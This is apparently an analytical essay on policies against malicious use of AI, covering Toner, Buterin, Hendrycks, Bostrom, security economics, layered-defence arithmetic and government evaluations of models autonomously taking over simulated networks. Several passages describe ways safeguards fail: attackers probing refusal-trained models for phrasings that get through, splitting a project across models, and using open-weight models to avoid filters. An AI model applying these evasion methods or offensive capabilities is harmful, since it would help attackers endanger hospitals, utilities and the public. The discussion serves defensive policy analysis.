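Developers and governments can lengthen the buffer in two ways. One is to delay wide availability, for instance by keeping new models private for some time after they first appear, as most leading developers did when Toner wrote. She supports limited nonproliferation efforts of this sort. The other is to forecast dangerous capabilities earlier, so that defenders can start work before those capabilities arrive. Some developers run trials that measure how much a model helps people with the steps of making a bioweapon. From such evidence, Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices create known pathogens.

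Extra time only helps if people use it, though, and the administrators hit by the Slammer worm had not used theirs. Toner calls for several large, urgent projects for each threat, but a policy that delays a model's release doesn't fund any of them.

She also admits that the strategy could fail. The buffer might be too short, infrastructure might be too hard to overhaul, or a new technique might suddenly make already widely available models much better at hacking. If AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil, she writes, "I don't particularly like our chances". She still prefers the strategy to a clampdown, which she thinks would harm freedom and wouldn't work.

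### Buterin's defensive acceleration

In *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues for starting on defences without waiting for a specific threat. He wants society to develop protective technologies faster than destructive ones, an approach he calls "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", or d/acc. He emphasizes decentralization because he thinks free societies do best when defence is easy. When attack is easy, he expects conflict, followed by rule by whoever is strongest or by a protector who never gives up power.

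He illustrates the idea with an imaginary virus in 2042. Most buildings already filter their air, and people carry pocket testers that the makers update as soon as scientists sequence the virus. Hospitals can make a vaccine within weeks from open instructions. About 60 percent of people wear a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home if they are infected, and the outbreak ends within two months. The virus in the story is natural, but most of the same equipment would work against one that a terrorist released, whichever AI model the terrorist had used.

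Defences such as air filters are attractive because they don't require anyone to identify the attacker or control the model. Faster invention can make them cheaper, but someone still has to pay for them. A landlord who installs filters also protects the tenants' colleagues and relatives but collects no rent from them, so the public-good problem returns.

Buterin gives most attention to another objection, from people who work on AI safety. They told him that his plan would be fine if powerful AI were 50 years away, but that it might be only a few years away. In that case, they argued, speeding up good technologies is not enough, and governments must also slow down dangerous ones. He found this the most compelling criticism of his earlier writing on the subject.

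His reply begins with legal liability. He wants the users of an AI system to pay for the damage it does, since they decide how to use it. Many users could never pay for a catastrophe, so he would also make the companies that offer or develop the system liable. More unusually, he suggests holding owners liable if an AI takes over their equipment in a catastrophic attack. A water utility would then have a strong financial reason to replace its default passwords. But liability might also bankrupt a utility for a crime committed against it, so small utilities would probably need insurance or public help.

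Buterin prefers liability to detailed rules because detailed rules go out of date. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a leading model that Buterin says cost only $6 million to train. The bill used training cost to identify dangerous models, and Toner expects that cost to fall.

### Keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists

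In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and AI data company founder Alexandr Wang express less confidence in defence. They think society should spread a technology widely if it favours defenders, but restrict it if it favours attackers and could cause a catastrophe. They would restrict AI that can help to make bioweapons or attack critical infrastructure.

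Some proponents of external safeguards point to Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Despite its limited expertise, the cult killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000 in the attack. They argue that a similar group could do far more harm with step-by-step help from an AI. Their plan for preventing this has three parts, which correspond roughly to three ways such a group could get a dangerous model.

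The group might train or run its own model, which requires chips. For compute security, Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to know where every high-end AI chip is. Sellers would apply for a licence that names the chips and the recipient, and buyers would report resales. Inspectors would check that the chips were still in the declared data centre and that broken ones had been destroyed. A chip could also estimate its location from the time signals take to reach it, and shut down if it was in an unauthorised country.

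The group might steal a model or find a published one. Information security therefore means protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training and that anyone needs to run a copy. Under the proposal, companies would vet their employees, limit who can reach the weights and prepare for insiders who want to leak them. Countries would also agree not to publish the weights of models as capable as an expert virologist, because nobody can recall a published model.

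Finally, the group might open an account with an AI company. The proposed defense in this case is called AI security. Developers would train models to refuse dangerous requests, filter inputs and outputs, and interrupt the model if its internal activity suggests that it is working on a weapon. Companies would check customers' identities, so that a virologist with a real need could use functions that an anonymous user could not. The government would test these safeguards, and a developer would be presumed partly responsible if a criminal used its model to cause great harm. No single layer has to be perfect, and some systems reportedly withstood tens of thousands of attempts before anyone got through.

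The plan is meant to stop terrorists and small hostile states. Hendrycks and his co-authors don't think AI companies can secure themselves against a superpower's spies without spending years on it and losing much of their foreign talent, and they would rely on the threat of sabotage to restrain the great powers. So these three protections don't cover attacks by powerful states, which are a large part of the problem of malicious actors.

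Toner mainly objects that the plan tries to hold back a fixed capability forever. All three protections do become much less effective once a comparable open-weight model is available. But Hendrycks and colleagues agree with her more than she suggests. Answering a question about terrorism, they write that nonproliferation is "not a permanent defense against malicious use" and that it gives policymakers time to build resilience. Toner has found that many people who argue for nonproliferation, when she presses them, want a delay of only a year or two.

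Hendrycks and his co-authors set no date for lifting the controls and say little about which defences would make it safe to do so. They also argue that cures for engineered diseases take much longer to develop than the diseases themselves, which is a reason to doubt that such defences will come in time. If that is true, a temporary restriction could easily become permanent.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

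In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, considers what would happen if defence never caught up. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey balls are moderately harmful or mixed blessings. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom attributes the fact that humanity has not yet drawn one to luck, and notes that we cannot put a ball back.

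Bostrom's main example starts with the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A nuclear bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which few organisations can make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough. The government could have banned nuclear physics, but the dismissed students would have wondered why, and some would have worked out the reason, as would scientists abroad. It could have banned glass, but people would still have had plenty of it. Sooner or later, people with a grudge, a ransom demand or a delusion would have started destroying cities.

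The vulnerable world hypothesis is that some level of technology makes the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- Police cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from doing something highly illegal.
- Countries have no reliable way to solve global problems together when their vital interests are at stake.
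- People have very different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Devastation here means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of global GDP for over a decade. "Easy nukes" is what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability, in which individuals or small groups can too easily cause mass destruction. His other types involve states with an incentive to strike first, ordinary activities that add up to a disaster, and accidents.

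Bostrom doubts that persuasion or better mental health care could solve a Type-1 problem. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million, or 8,000 in a world of eight billion, would use such a weapon whatever the punishment. If a programme of persuasion halved that 8,000, it would prevent devastation only if causing it took between 4,000 and 8,000 attackers. If the number required is somewhere from one to 8,000, and is equally likely to fall within any doubling in that range, the programme would remove only about 8 percent of the risk. Bostrom himself estimates that halving the number of such people would reduce the risk by 5 or 10 percent.

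Bostrom finds similar limits in other measures. Secrecy is a stopgap because somebody else will make the same discovery. Controlling materials works well when they are scarce, as with uranium, but not when they are already everywhere. This leaves preventive policing, in which the state watches people closely enough to stop anyone who starts preparing an attack. He illustrates this with a society where everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and software flags suspicious behaviour for officers to review. He adds global governance because a pandemic that kills billions worldwide could start in a single country that refused to police its people.

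Bostrom also does not think that governments could safely wait for the danger to appear. A surveillance system of this kind would take years to build, but the warning might come only hours or days before an attack, so the system might have to be built beforehand and kept mostly switched off. He admits that this would make oppression more likely.

Bostrom calls mass surveillance necessary only if some technology makes mass destruction easy enough. A commenter on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that critics often read this as a recommendation for a police state. The commenter states the condition too narrowly, as a biotechnological black ball with which one person could kill billions. Bostrom's argument also covers other technologies, including his nuclear example. He does not claim that the hypothesis is true, only that it would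 be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false. He also declines to say whether more surveillance and global governance would be good overall.

The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable to anything like easy nukes, and warns against relying too much on governance. Buterin objects that the central authority is often the source of the danger, and notes that the Covid pandemic may have come from research that major governments funded. Bostrom's partial answer is to design the system so that several independent bodies must consent before anyone can use it, but he leaves open whether this would work in practice.

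In the paper's nuclear example, the vulnerability lasts until some affordable technology can stop the explosions from doing unacceptable damage, or for good if no such technology is possible. Temporary safeguards make sense against a threat that defences will eventually meet, while people who want permanent ones expect that some threats will never be met this way. Bostrom suggests starting with modest steps in the riskiest fields, such as requiring background checks in certain laboratories and having a few closely monitored companies make synthetic DNA, so that not everyone owns a machine for it. These steps are close to what Toner wants, although the worst case Bostrom describes is much more extreme.

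### Slowing the frontier

A slowdown in frontier development is a third way to gain time. It would delay the first appearance of a capability, whereas limits on access delay the spread of one that already exists. In 2026, calls for a slowdown included an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

The effect of a slowdown on malicious actors would depend on what other developers did in the meantime. Suppose a new hacking skill would reach frontier models in January 2028 and become widely available a year later. If the leading developers slowed down by a year, the skill would reach frontier models in January 2029. Smaller developers who learn mainly by copying the leaders would also be a year late, so the adaptation buffer would still last a year, and defenders would have an extra year to prepare before it began. But if the smaller developers kept their own pace, they might reach the skill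 at about the same time as the leaders. The buffer would then nearly disappear, leaving defenders little or no time with a better model than the attackers.

A slowdown would do very little about capabilities that have already spread. A criminal who has downloaded a model keeps it and can use any new technique for getting more out of it. A slowdown would mainly help against threats that have not arrived yet, by making it less likely that defenders face several new dangers at once, the situation that worries Toner most. Defenders would still have to use the time for work such as replacing old software at utilities.

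Hendrycks and his co-authors reject a voluntary halt. They argue that militaries want the same abilities that would trigger it, such as hacking, and that without a way to verify compliance, each side would expect the other to continue in secret. This objection matters a great deal for hostile states. It is weaker against a slowdown meant to keep ahead of ordinary criminals, because most criminals depend on models built by someone else.

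Buterin has proposed a way to enforce a slowdown if liability proved too weak. Large-scale AI hardware would contain a chip that lets the hardware keep running only if it receives three signatures each week from major international bodies, at least one of them with no ties to a military. The bodies could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two by withholding their signatures. They would have to approve all the machines or none, so they couldn't shut down only one country's machines.

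Buterin designed this brake for an emergency in which AI itself is close to superhuman and starting to look dangerous. It would be poorly targeted against malicious people. It deliberately leaves consumer hardware alone, so a criminal could keep using a small model on a laptop, while a hospital that relied on a data centre to detect intruders might lose its protection. The plan also requires governments to put the chip in their own machines, but Buterin expects safety rules to exempt the military.

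### Where these views part from the belief in internal defences

Narayanan and Kapoor also want outside help for hospitals and power grids, which narrows the dispute with them. Much of what remains is about whether attackers or defenders gain first from AI. They cite the automated search for software flaws as a precedent that favoured defenders. Hendrycks and his co-authors reply that finding a flaw is different from fixing it. A browser such as Chrome gets frequent updates, but a power plant may be unable to shut down for one, or may depend on software whose maker has gone out of business. Both sides can be right, in which case the same AI model would make browsers safer and power plants less safe.

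Some people answer that defenders can always use a newer model than the attackers have. Toner thinks this will work to some extent in some cases, and includes it in her strategy. But a defender such as a power plant needs both access to the newer model and someone who knows how to use it. Trusted-access programmes are an attempt to provide at least the access.

A second disagreement is about whether society can survive the first attack and learn from it. Bostrom compares two cases in which five semi-skilled people need a year to build a weapon. One bulky nuclear bomb could destroy part of a city, but most other cities would probably escape. A pathogen that kills billions after a single release would leave no chance to improve the defences afterwards. The history of worms and spam supports internal defence against attacks that society can recover from, including some very expensive ones, but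 it gives almost no support for waiting to see what happens with such a pathogen.

The case for restrictions also depends on how long they last. Hendrycks and his co-authors report a correlation of more than 95 percent between the computing power used to train a model and its performance, and conclude that control of chips would greatly limit what terrorists can do. But this correlation is compatible with Toner's argument, because more chips can produce a better model in any given year even if matching last year's model takes fewer chips than it used to. The correlation is therefore a good reason to think that chip controls can keep terrorists from getting frontier models, but a much weaker reason to think that the controls can keep a particular capability from them for long.

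A safeguard that has to last longer tends to be more expensive and to restrict civil liberties more. A government needs the cooperation of only a few companies to delay a new model's release by six months, and the delay mainly hurts the researchers and businesses who have to wait. Once a model with the same capability can run on a laptop, the government would have to monitor what people do on their laptops to prevent misuse.

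## What security engineering offers as a comparison

Engineers who protect computers have worked for half a century on how to defend people against an opponent who adapts, a problem that both camps face. Their field, security engineering, has principles for designing protections, some arithmetic for combining them, and a branch of economics that studies why people leave good protections unused. Much of this applies to malicious actors who use AI, but less of it applies to the worst attacks.

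### An opponent who chooses

A bridge engineer can estimate from weather records how strong future storms will be. Records of past attacks are a poorer guide, because attackers can also study them and change their methods. Security engineers therefore begin with a threat model, a description of who might attack, what they want, what they can do and what they already know. A jeweller might plan for a passer-by who grabs a watch, a gang with a stolen van, and an employee who knows the alarm code. A thicker window would help against the gang but not the employee. A water utility's threat model would distinguish an extortionist, who wants money and may give up if the work takes too long, from a hostile state that wants the pumps to stop during a war.

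The attacker usually has the easier task, since one unguarded way in is enough, while the defender has to guard all of them. Ross Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), put numbers on this. He imagined a program with a million bugs, each so obscure that a tester would need a billion hours on average to come across it. An attacker with a day job tests the program for 1,000 hours a year, and an army's defenders test it for 10 million. The attacker can expect to find one bug in a year and the defenders about 10,000. But different testers find different bugs, so there is only about a 1 percent chance that the defenders have found the attacker's. (Anderson gives 100,000 bugs and 10 percent, which would take ten times as much testing, but his point survives the correction.)

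Anderson saw some possible solutions. A better programming tool can remove a whole class of bugs at once, and engineers can try to make the part of a system that security depends on small enough to check completely. Defenders could also do far more testing. In his example, 5 billion hours of it would find more than 99 percent of the bugs. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) describes a 2019 analysis by Garfinkel and Dafoe that found the same pattern, in which extra investment on both sides favours attackers at first and defenders later. This pattern gives a theoretical reason to hope that AI tools that search for flaws will help defenders, although somebody still has to fix the flaws they find.

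### Principles for designing a protection

Kerckhoffs's principle, named after Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote about military ciphers in 1883, is that a system should remain secure even if the enemy knows its design, as long as the key stays secret. A combination safe meets this standard because anyone can buy the same model and take it apart without learning the owner's combination. An owner who thinks someone has seen the combination can change it in minutes. If the safe's security depended on a secret design, the manufacturer would have to replace every safe once the design leaked.

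The mathematician Claude Shannon's version was "The enemy knows the system", which Smith (2012) repeats with approval in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*. Smith notes that even the US National Security Agency, which resisted open designs for decades, now protects classified information with a cipher that came from a public competition. For an AI company, the principle means that a filter against dangerous requests should still work after criminals have learned how the company built it. They can learn a lot just by sending requests and seeing which ones get through.

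Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the classic list of eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Three of them matter most here.

Least privilege means giving each person or program only the access the job requires. A hotel cleaner's key card might open only the rooms on one floor, so a thief who steals it can't get into the rest of the hotel. The principle limits what the thief gains but doesn't prevent the theft. At the Monterrey water utility, where a server linked the offices to the water supply, least privilege would let only the few people who run the pumps log in to that server.

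Fail-safe defaults deny access unless somebody has specifically granted it. Smith's example is a shop's emergency exit, which stays locked to people outside and which staff may use only in an emergency. Hendrycks and his co-authors want companies to check customers before helping them with virology, which follows the same principle. The alternative is to list every bad customer, which no company can do.

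Complete mediation means checking permission every time someone requests access, without relying on an earlier check. Airports do this when they rescreen passengers who leave the secure area and return. An AI company that verified a customer only when the account opened would miss a criminal who bought the account later.

Smith thinks complete mediation is no longer central in practice. Firewalls, spam filters and antivirus programs now make separate decisions, and no single device has enough information to catch everything. Limits on AI misuse have the same problem, because a malicious actor can divide a project among several companies' models so that each company sees only requests that look harmless.

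Saltzer and Schroeder also discussed two ideas from physical security that they thought applied only imperfectly to computers. One was to measure a protection by its work factor, the effort an attacker needs to defeat it. The other was to record attacks even when nothing blocks them, though they worried that an intruder would alter the record. According to Smith, most practitioners now accept both ideas. Both are important when an attacker can try many times.

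### Several layers in a row

Any single protection can fail, so security engineers use several in a row. This is called defence in depth, and Smith's definition includes the important condition that the layers should be independent.

Suppose each of three layers stops 90 percent of attacks. If they are independent, getting past one makes it no easier to get past the next, and the share of attacks that gets through all three is:

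0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

That is 1 in 1,000. Now suppose that the layers have a flaw in common, and that 5 percent of attempts exploit it and defeat all three at once. The other 95 percent face the layers as before:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 0.051

About 5.1 percent of attacks now get through, roughly 50 times as many. A fourth layer with the same flaw would leave the total just above 5 percent. An unrelated fourth layer that stopped only half of all attacks would bring it down to about 2.5 percent. So a mediocre protection of a different kind can help more than another good one of the same kind. The flaw is also easy to miss, because someone who tested the three layers one at a time would find that each still stopped more than 85 percent of attacks.

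AI safeguards could easily share a weakness. If a company's model and the filters on its inputs and outputs all learned from similar examples, a harmful request disguised in an unusual way might get past all of them. A much larger shared weakness is that an attacker with a comparable open-weight model can avoid them all. Sealing off parts of a hospital's network, or screening orders for synthetic DNA, would still work against that attacker.

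The number of attempts matters too. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, considers *N* independent attempts against *n* layers, each of which fails with probability *p*. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is:

1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ

With the three independent layers above, attackers have about a 10 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, and a 63 percent chance in 1,000. Three more layers of the same quality would cut the chance after 1,000 attempts to 0.1 percent. Lohn's main result is that a few extra layers, or slightly better ones, can make up for an exponential increase in attempts. But if the layers have the common flaw, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is more than 99 percent, and adding layers with the same flaw changes it almost not at all.

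AI makes this calculation more relevant. A worm repeats the same attack, so a computer that withstands it once will usually withstand it again. AI agents might vary their attempts and learn from them. Lohn models an attacker who, after breaking a layer once, can break it every time. Against three layers that each stop 90 percent of attempts, this attacker needs about 30 attempts on average, compared with 1,000 for one who doesn't learn.

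Defenders then have to catch the attacker during the failed attempts. If they notice 5 percent of those attempts and throw the attacker out, about a third of such attackers still get through all three layers. If they notice 20 percent, fewer than 5 percent of the attackers get through. This supports the advice to water utilities to invest in detecting intruders as well as in keeping them out.

Lohn's example has 100,000 attackers and 15 layers of defence. Each layer takes about 20 attempts to break, and defenders notice 5 percent of attempts. He puts the chance of at least one success below 5 percent. This looks far too low, because his formula assumes that every attacker needs the average number of attempts. Breaking a layer is partly luck in his model, and a few of the 100,000 attackers will be very lucky. If we allow for luck, at least one success is almost certain, and the defenders need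 about 22 layers to bring the chance below 5 percent. Seven extra layers are still few compared with 100,000 attackers, so his broader point holds. But Lohn notes that each added defence may slow down work, annoy users or cost money, and few organisations could run 22 truly independent layers.

### Who pays when security fails

Many organisations don't have even three good layers. Anderson's explanation is that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as bad technology.

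Anderson's best-known evidence concerns cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries became careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud even though they spent less on security, because they spent the money more effectively. Anderson (2012), in *Security Economics*, traces the comparison to a paper he wrote in 1993. The banks surely differed in other ways too, so this isn't a clean experiment. But it illustrates well how an outside rule can produce an internal defence, because American law made the banks pay for fraud and they worked out for themselves how to prevent it.

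Anderson takes a second example from the economist Hal Varian. In early 2000, attackers took over large numbers of private computers and used them to flood well-known websites with traffic. An owner might gladly spend $100 on software to protect their computer, but probably wouldn't spend even $1 to stop it from attacking Amazon. Varian proposed charging the networks that the traffic came from, since they could press their customers to install protection or supply it themselves. *Information Security Economics* reports a proposal by Camp and Wolfram to treat insecure computers like air pollution, with tradable credits similar to those for carbon.

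Even people who want to pay for security often can't tell whether they are getting it. Anderson borrows an example from the economist George Akerlof. A market has 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers offer the average, $2,000. The owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, so only bad cars remain and the price falls to $1,000. Security products have the same problem, because a weak one and a strong one look alike until somebody attacks.

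Independent testing is the usual remedy, but it matters who pays the tester. The US government once ran its own evaluations of products it intended to rely on. Under a later international scheme, the Common Criteria, vendors chose and paid the evaluators. This encouraged vendors to look for the most lenient ones. An AI company that picks and pays the people who test its safeguards would have the same incentive.

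Governments also have mixed incentives. Anderson imagined the head of an American intelligence agency who learns of a new flaw in Windows. Reporting it would protect 250 million Americans, while keeping quiet would let the agency spy on 500 million Europeans and Japanese. Murphy and Stone recount a similar case before the WannaCry attack of 2017, in which the National Security Agency knew about a Windows flaw for years and told Microsoft only after outsiders had leaked it. Attackers whom investigators linked to North Korea then used the flaw to lock hundreds of thousands of computers, at a cost of more than $4 billion.

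### Whose effort counts

Liability works well when an organisation controls its own security, but many organisations depend on one another for security. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* distinguishes three cases by whose effort determines the result. Suppose three hospitals share a patient records system and spend 1, 4 and 10 hours a week on security. The table uses these hours as a simple measure of protection.

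| Case | When it would apply | Protection now | If the 1-hour hospital adds 2 hours | If the 10-hour hospital adds 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | An intruder at any hospital can reach all the records | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Best shot | Whichever hospital finds a flaw in the shared software passes on the fix | 10 | 10 | 12 |
| Total effort | Every hour spent cleaning infected machines reduces attacks on all three | 15 | 17 | 17 |

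In the weakest-link case, the largest hospital gains nothing from its last nine hours. It would do better to pay for security at the smallest hospital, and a government could get the same result with a minimum standard or a grant. In the best-shot case, the smaller hospitals can leave the work to the largest, so it makes sense to fund one excellent team and share its findings with everyone. In the total-effort case, every hospital can help, but each is tempted to free-ride.

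AI misuse involves all of these. Limiting access to a dangerous model resembles a weakest-link problem, because a single developer who publishes an equally capable model undoes everyone else's restraint. Finding flaws in widely used software is closer to a best-shot problem, because one good team with a good model can help millions of users. Installing the fixes is closer to a weakest-link problem, because a single unpatched computer can let an intruder into an entire network.

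*Security investment (failures) in five economic environments* adds a "weakest target" case, in which attackers go only for the least protected hospital. The other two can then escape harm by being slightly better protected, even if their own security is poor.

### Why most weak targets escape

Most people ignore most security advice and are not regularly harmed, even though in the traditional threat model an attacker tries everything until something works, and a defender who leaves one gap will lose. Herley's *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* points out that this model cannot apply to everybody, because two billion users would outnumber even two million online criminals by a thousand to one.

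*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) argues that many weak targets are safe because attacking them doesn't pay. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally get a criminal into their bank account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth. A criminal who attacks on a large scale has to make money on average, including the failed attacks.

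In some scams, the criminal researches each target, writes a personal message and answers questions. If one target in 1,000 pays, and the average payment is $2,000, the expected return is $2 per target. If each attempt costs $5, a criminal who tries 100,000 people takes in $200,000 but spends $500,000, for a loss of $300,000. If AI does most of the work and the cost per attempt falls to $0.50, the same campaign costs $50,000 and makes a profit of $150,000, even though the targets are no weaker than before.

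Cheaper attempts also let criminals be less selective. Herley considers a population in which one person in 10,000 would be profitable to attack, and a criminal who needs one success in every 20 attempts. The criminal has to find a visible sign, such as an occupation or address, that is about 500 times as common among the profitable targets as among everyone else, and few signs are that informative. If each attempt cost a tenth as much, one success in 200 would be enough, and the sign would need to be only 50 times as common.

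Allodi and Massacci found in data on mass attacks against computer systems that attackers also economize on effort. Developing a working attack takes a lot of effort regardless of how many systems it is used against, so mass attackers tend to use one flaw per version of a program, prefer flaws that are easy to exploit, and are slow to adopt new ones. AI that reduces the effort of writing attack code would weaken each of these tendencies, leaving defenders who had relied on them less time to respond.

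Murphy and Stone think that this threatens a large part of the economy. They describe "trailing-edge organizations" that run old software and have too few security staff. According to British government figures they cite, only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 40 percent used two-factor authentication. Murphy and Stone suggest that such neglect may have been a fairly rational bet that nobody would bother to attack. They call it a form of security by obscurity, although these firms rely on criminals overlooking them rather than on the secret design that Kerckhoffs discussed. They expect AI to reduce the labour and skill an attack requires and to make attackers harder to identify. They also expect firms to invest more in security, but mostly after suffering substantial damage.

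But cheap labour doesn't remove every cost. Herley argues that getting into an account is often much easier than getting money out of it. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so thieves need "money mules", people who receive the stolen money and send it on in a form the bank can't recall. A network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned its owners only $2.7 million. If moving the money accounted for $2.50 of the $5 in the example above, the scam would lose money even with AI doing everything else for free.

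Being unprofitable to attack protects a target only from people who want a profit. WannaCry's victims paid about $250,000 in ransom, a tiny fraction of the damage it caused. A terrorist or a hostile state may be willing to attack at a loss.

### Where the comparison holds and where it weakens

The economic lessons of security engineering apply well here, because people underspend on protecting strangers with or without AI. The arithmetic of layered defenses also applies, whether a layer is a firewall, a customer check or a locked laboratory, as long as the estimates are sound and the layers don't share a flaw.

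The security practice of disclosing flaws carries over to AI where somebody can act on the disclosure. A researcher who finds a way around an AI company's filter can report it, and the company can change the filter on its own servers for every customer at once. Fixing software that other organisations run takes longer. The makers of a program used by the credit agency Equifax announced a serious flaw on 6 March 2017. Equifax patched most of its systems within days but missed an old web application. Attackers got in through it on 13 May and took records on about 148 million Americans before the company noticed at the end of July. Murphy and Stone expect AI to turn announcements like this into working attacks faster, which would make such delays more dangerous.

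The comparison becomes weaker when nobody can patch the target. Lohn's model assumes that defenders repair every broken layer after they discover an attack, so the next attacker has to start again. Nobody can update the human immune system overnight, or recall an open-weight model after people have downloaded it. The next attacker can therefore use the same flaw, and publishing it may help attackers more than defenders. Kerckhoffs's principle is also less reassuring here, because it relies on a key that the owner can change.

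AI models are also less predictable than ordinary software when used as protections. A correctly programmed file system that denies a user access will do so every time. The National Academies observe that generative AI offers no such clear guarantees, and that even experts can't always predict what a model will do. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests therefore refuses by default only most of the time. It may refuse 99 percent of the requests in a test, but an attacker will look for the kinds that get through and use them repeatedly. This is a good reason to surround models with ordinary controls that follow fixed rules, such as limits on which accounts can reach them and which other systems they can reach. AI is unpredictable for attackers who rely on it too, but they can usually try again when it fails.

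The comparison is weakest when a single failure is irreversible. A bank that faces 10,000 fraudulent withdrawals a year and lets 1 in 1,000 through can refund ten customers and study what went wrong. If a safeguard with the same failure rate controlled access to a pathogen that could kill millions, about 700 attempts by malicious actors would make at least one success more likely than not. There may never be 700 serious attempts, but no one could undo the deaths caused by a successful one. Herley's objection to the traditional threat model also loses its force here, because he accepts that a defender can't neglect any defence if the asset is infinitely valuable, and a society's survival comes close to that.

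Security engineers have experience protecting things that must not fail even once. Smith describes the safe that held the launch codes for Titan II nuclear missiles, which had two padlocks so that neither member of the launch crew could open it alone. This precaution is practical for a few missile crews, and perhaps a few laboratories, but would be very hard to impose on everyone who uses AI.

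## Whether AI helps software attackers or defenders first

Software should be one of the easier areas to defend against AI-assisted attacks. Developers can usually fix a flaw once they know about it, and most victims survive an attack and can learn from it. But attackers and defenders can use the same AI model to find flaws, so a lot depends on who uses it first and what they do next.

Suppose an AI model finds a flaw in appointment software used by 3,000 clinics. If the software's maker is running the model, it can send all of them a fix, but if a criminal is, every clinic is open to attack without knowing it. Even when the maker finds the flaw first, the fix shows attackers where it was, so a clinic that doesn't install the fix may be in more danger than before. Programmes such as Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak are meant to give defenders a head start, but this protects only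 the clinics that install the fixes.

### More searching can help either side

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, worked out what happens when attackers and defenders both get better at finding flaws. Their model counts the flaws that the attacker finds and the defender has missed. Suppose a program has *N* flaws, the attacker finds *A* of them, and the defender finds and fixes *D*. If the two searches are independent, the attacker can expect to have this many usable flaws:

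*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

For a program with ten flaws, and two sides that are equally good at finding them, the results are:

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use, on average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |

Better tools help the attacker until each side finds half of the flaws. After that, they help the defender, who has already fixed most of the flaws the attacker finds. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in ground invasions, where an attacker can break through gaps in a thinly held border until the defender has enough troops to leave none. Anderson's imaginary program with a million bugs is well short of the halfway point, since the army's testers had found only 1 percent of them.

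The model makes some strong assumptions. One is that attackers and defenders find flaws independently. If both use similar AI tools, they may well find the same flaws, which would favour the defender. For this reason Garfinkel and Dafoe call the short-term effect of automated searching ambiguous, even though their basic model predicts that attackers gain at first. Another assumption is that nobody adds new flaws. Programmers do add flaws as they write new code, so defenders win in the long run only if they find flaws faster than programmers create them.

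In the model, a flaw is also harmless once the defender has found it, but a water utility that runs somebody else's software still has to install the fix. If the software's maker finds all ten flaws and the utility installs only six of the fixes, an attacker who finds all ten can still use four. Such a utility may never see the improvement shown at the bottom of the table, even if both sides get better at searching.

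### What models could do by December 2026

In February 2026, Bengio, Clare and colleagues still thought that AI systems could not reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks without human help, according to TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*. Within about two months, test results began to make this judgement outdated.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, builds simulated company networks and instructs models to take them over. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes one such network, The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates a human would need about 20 hours to complete. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* adds results for a newer version of Mythos Preview and for a second network, Cooling Tower,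 which includes industrial equipment. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported on a much harder network.

| Results published | Network | Model | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
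| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The counts for the two OpenAI Astra models come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. They leave out one GPT-6 Astra run that a technical fault cut short.

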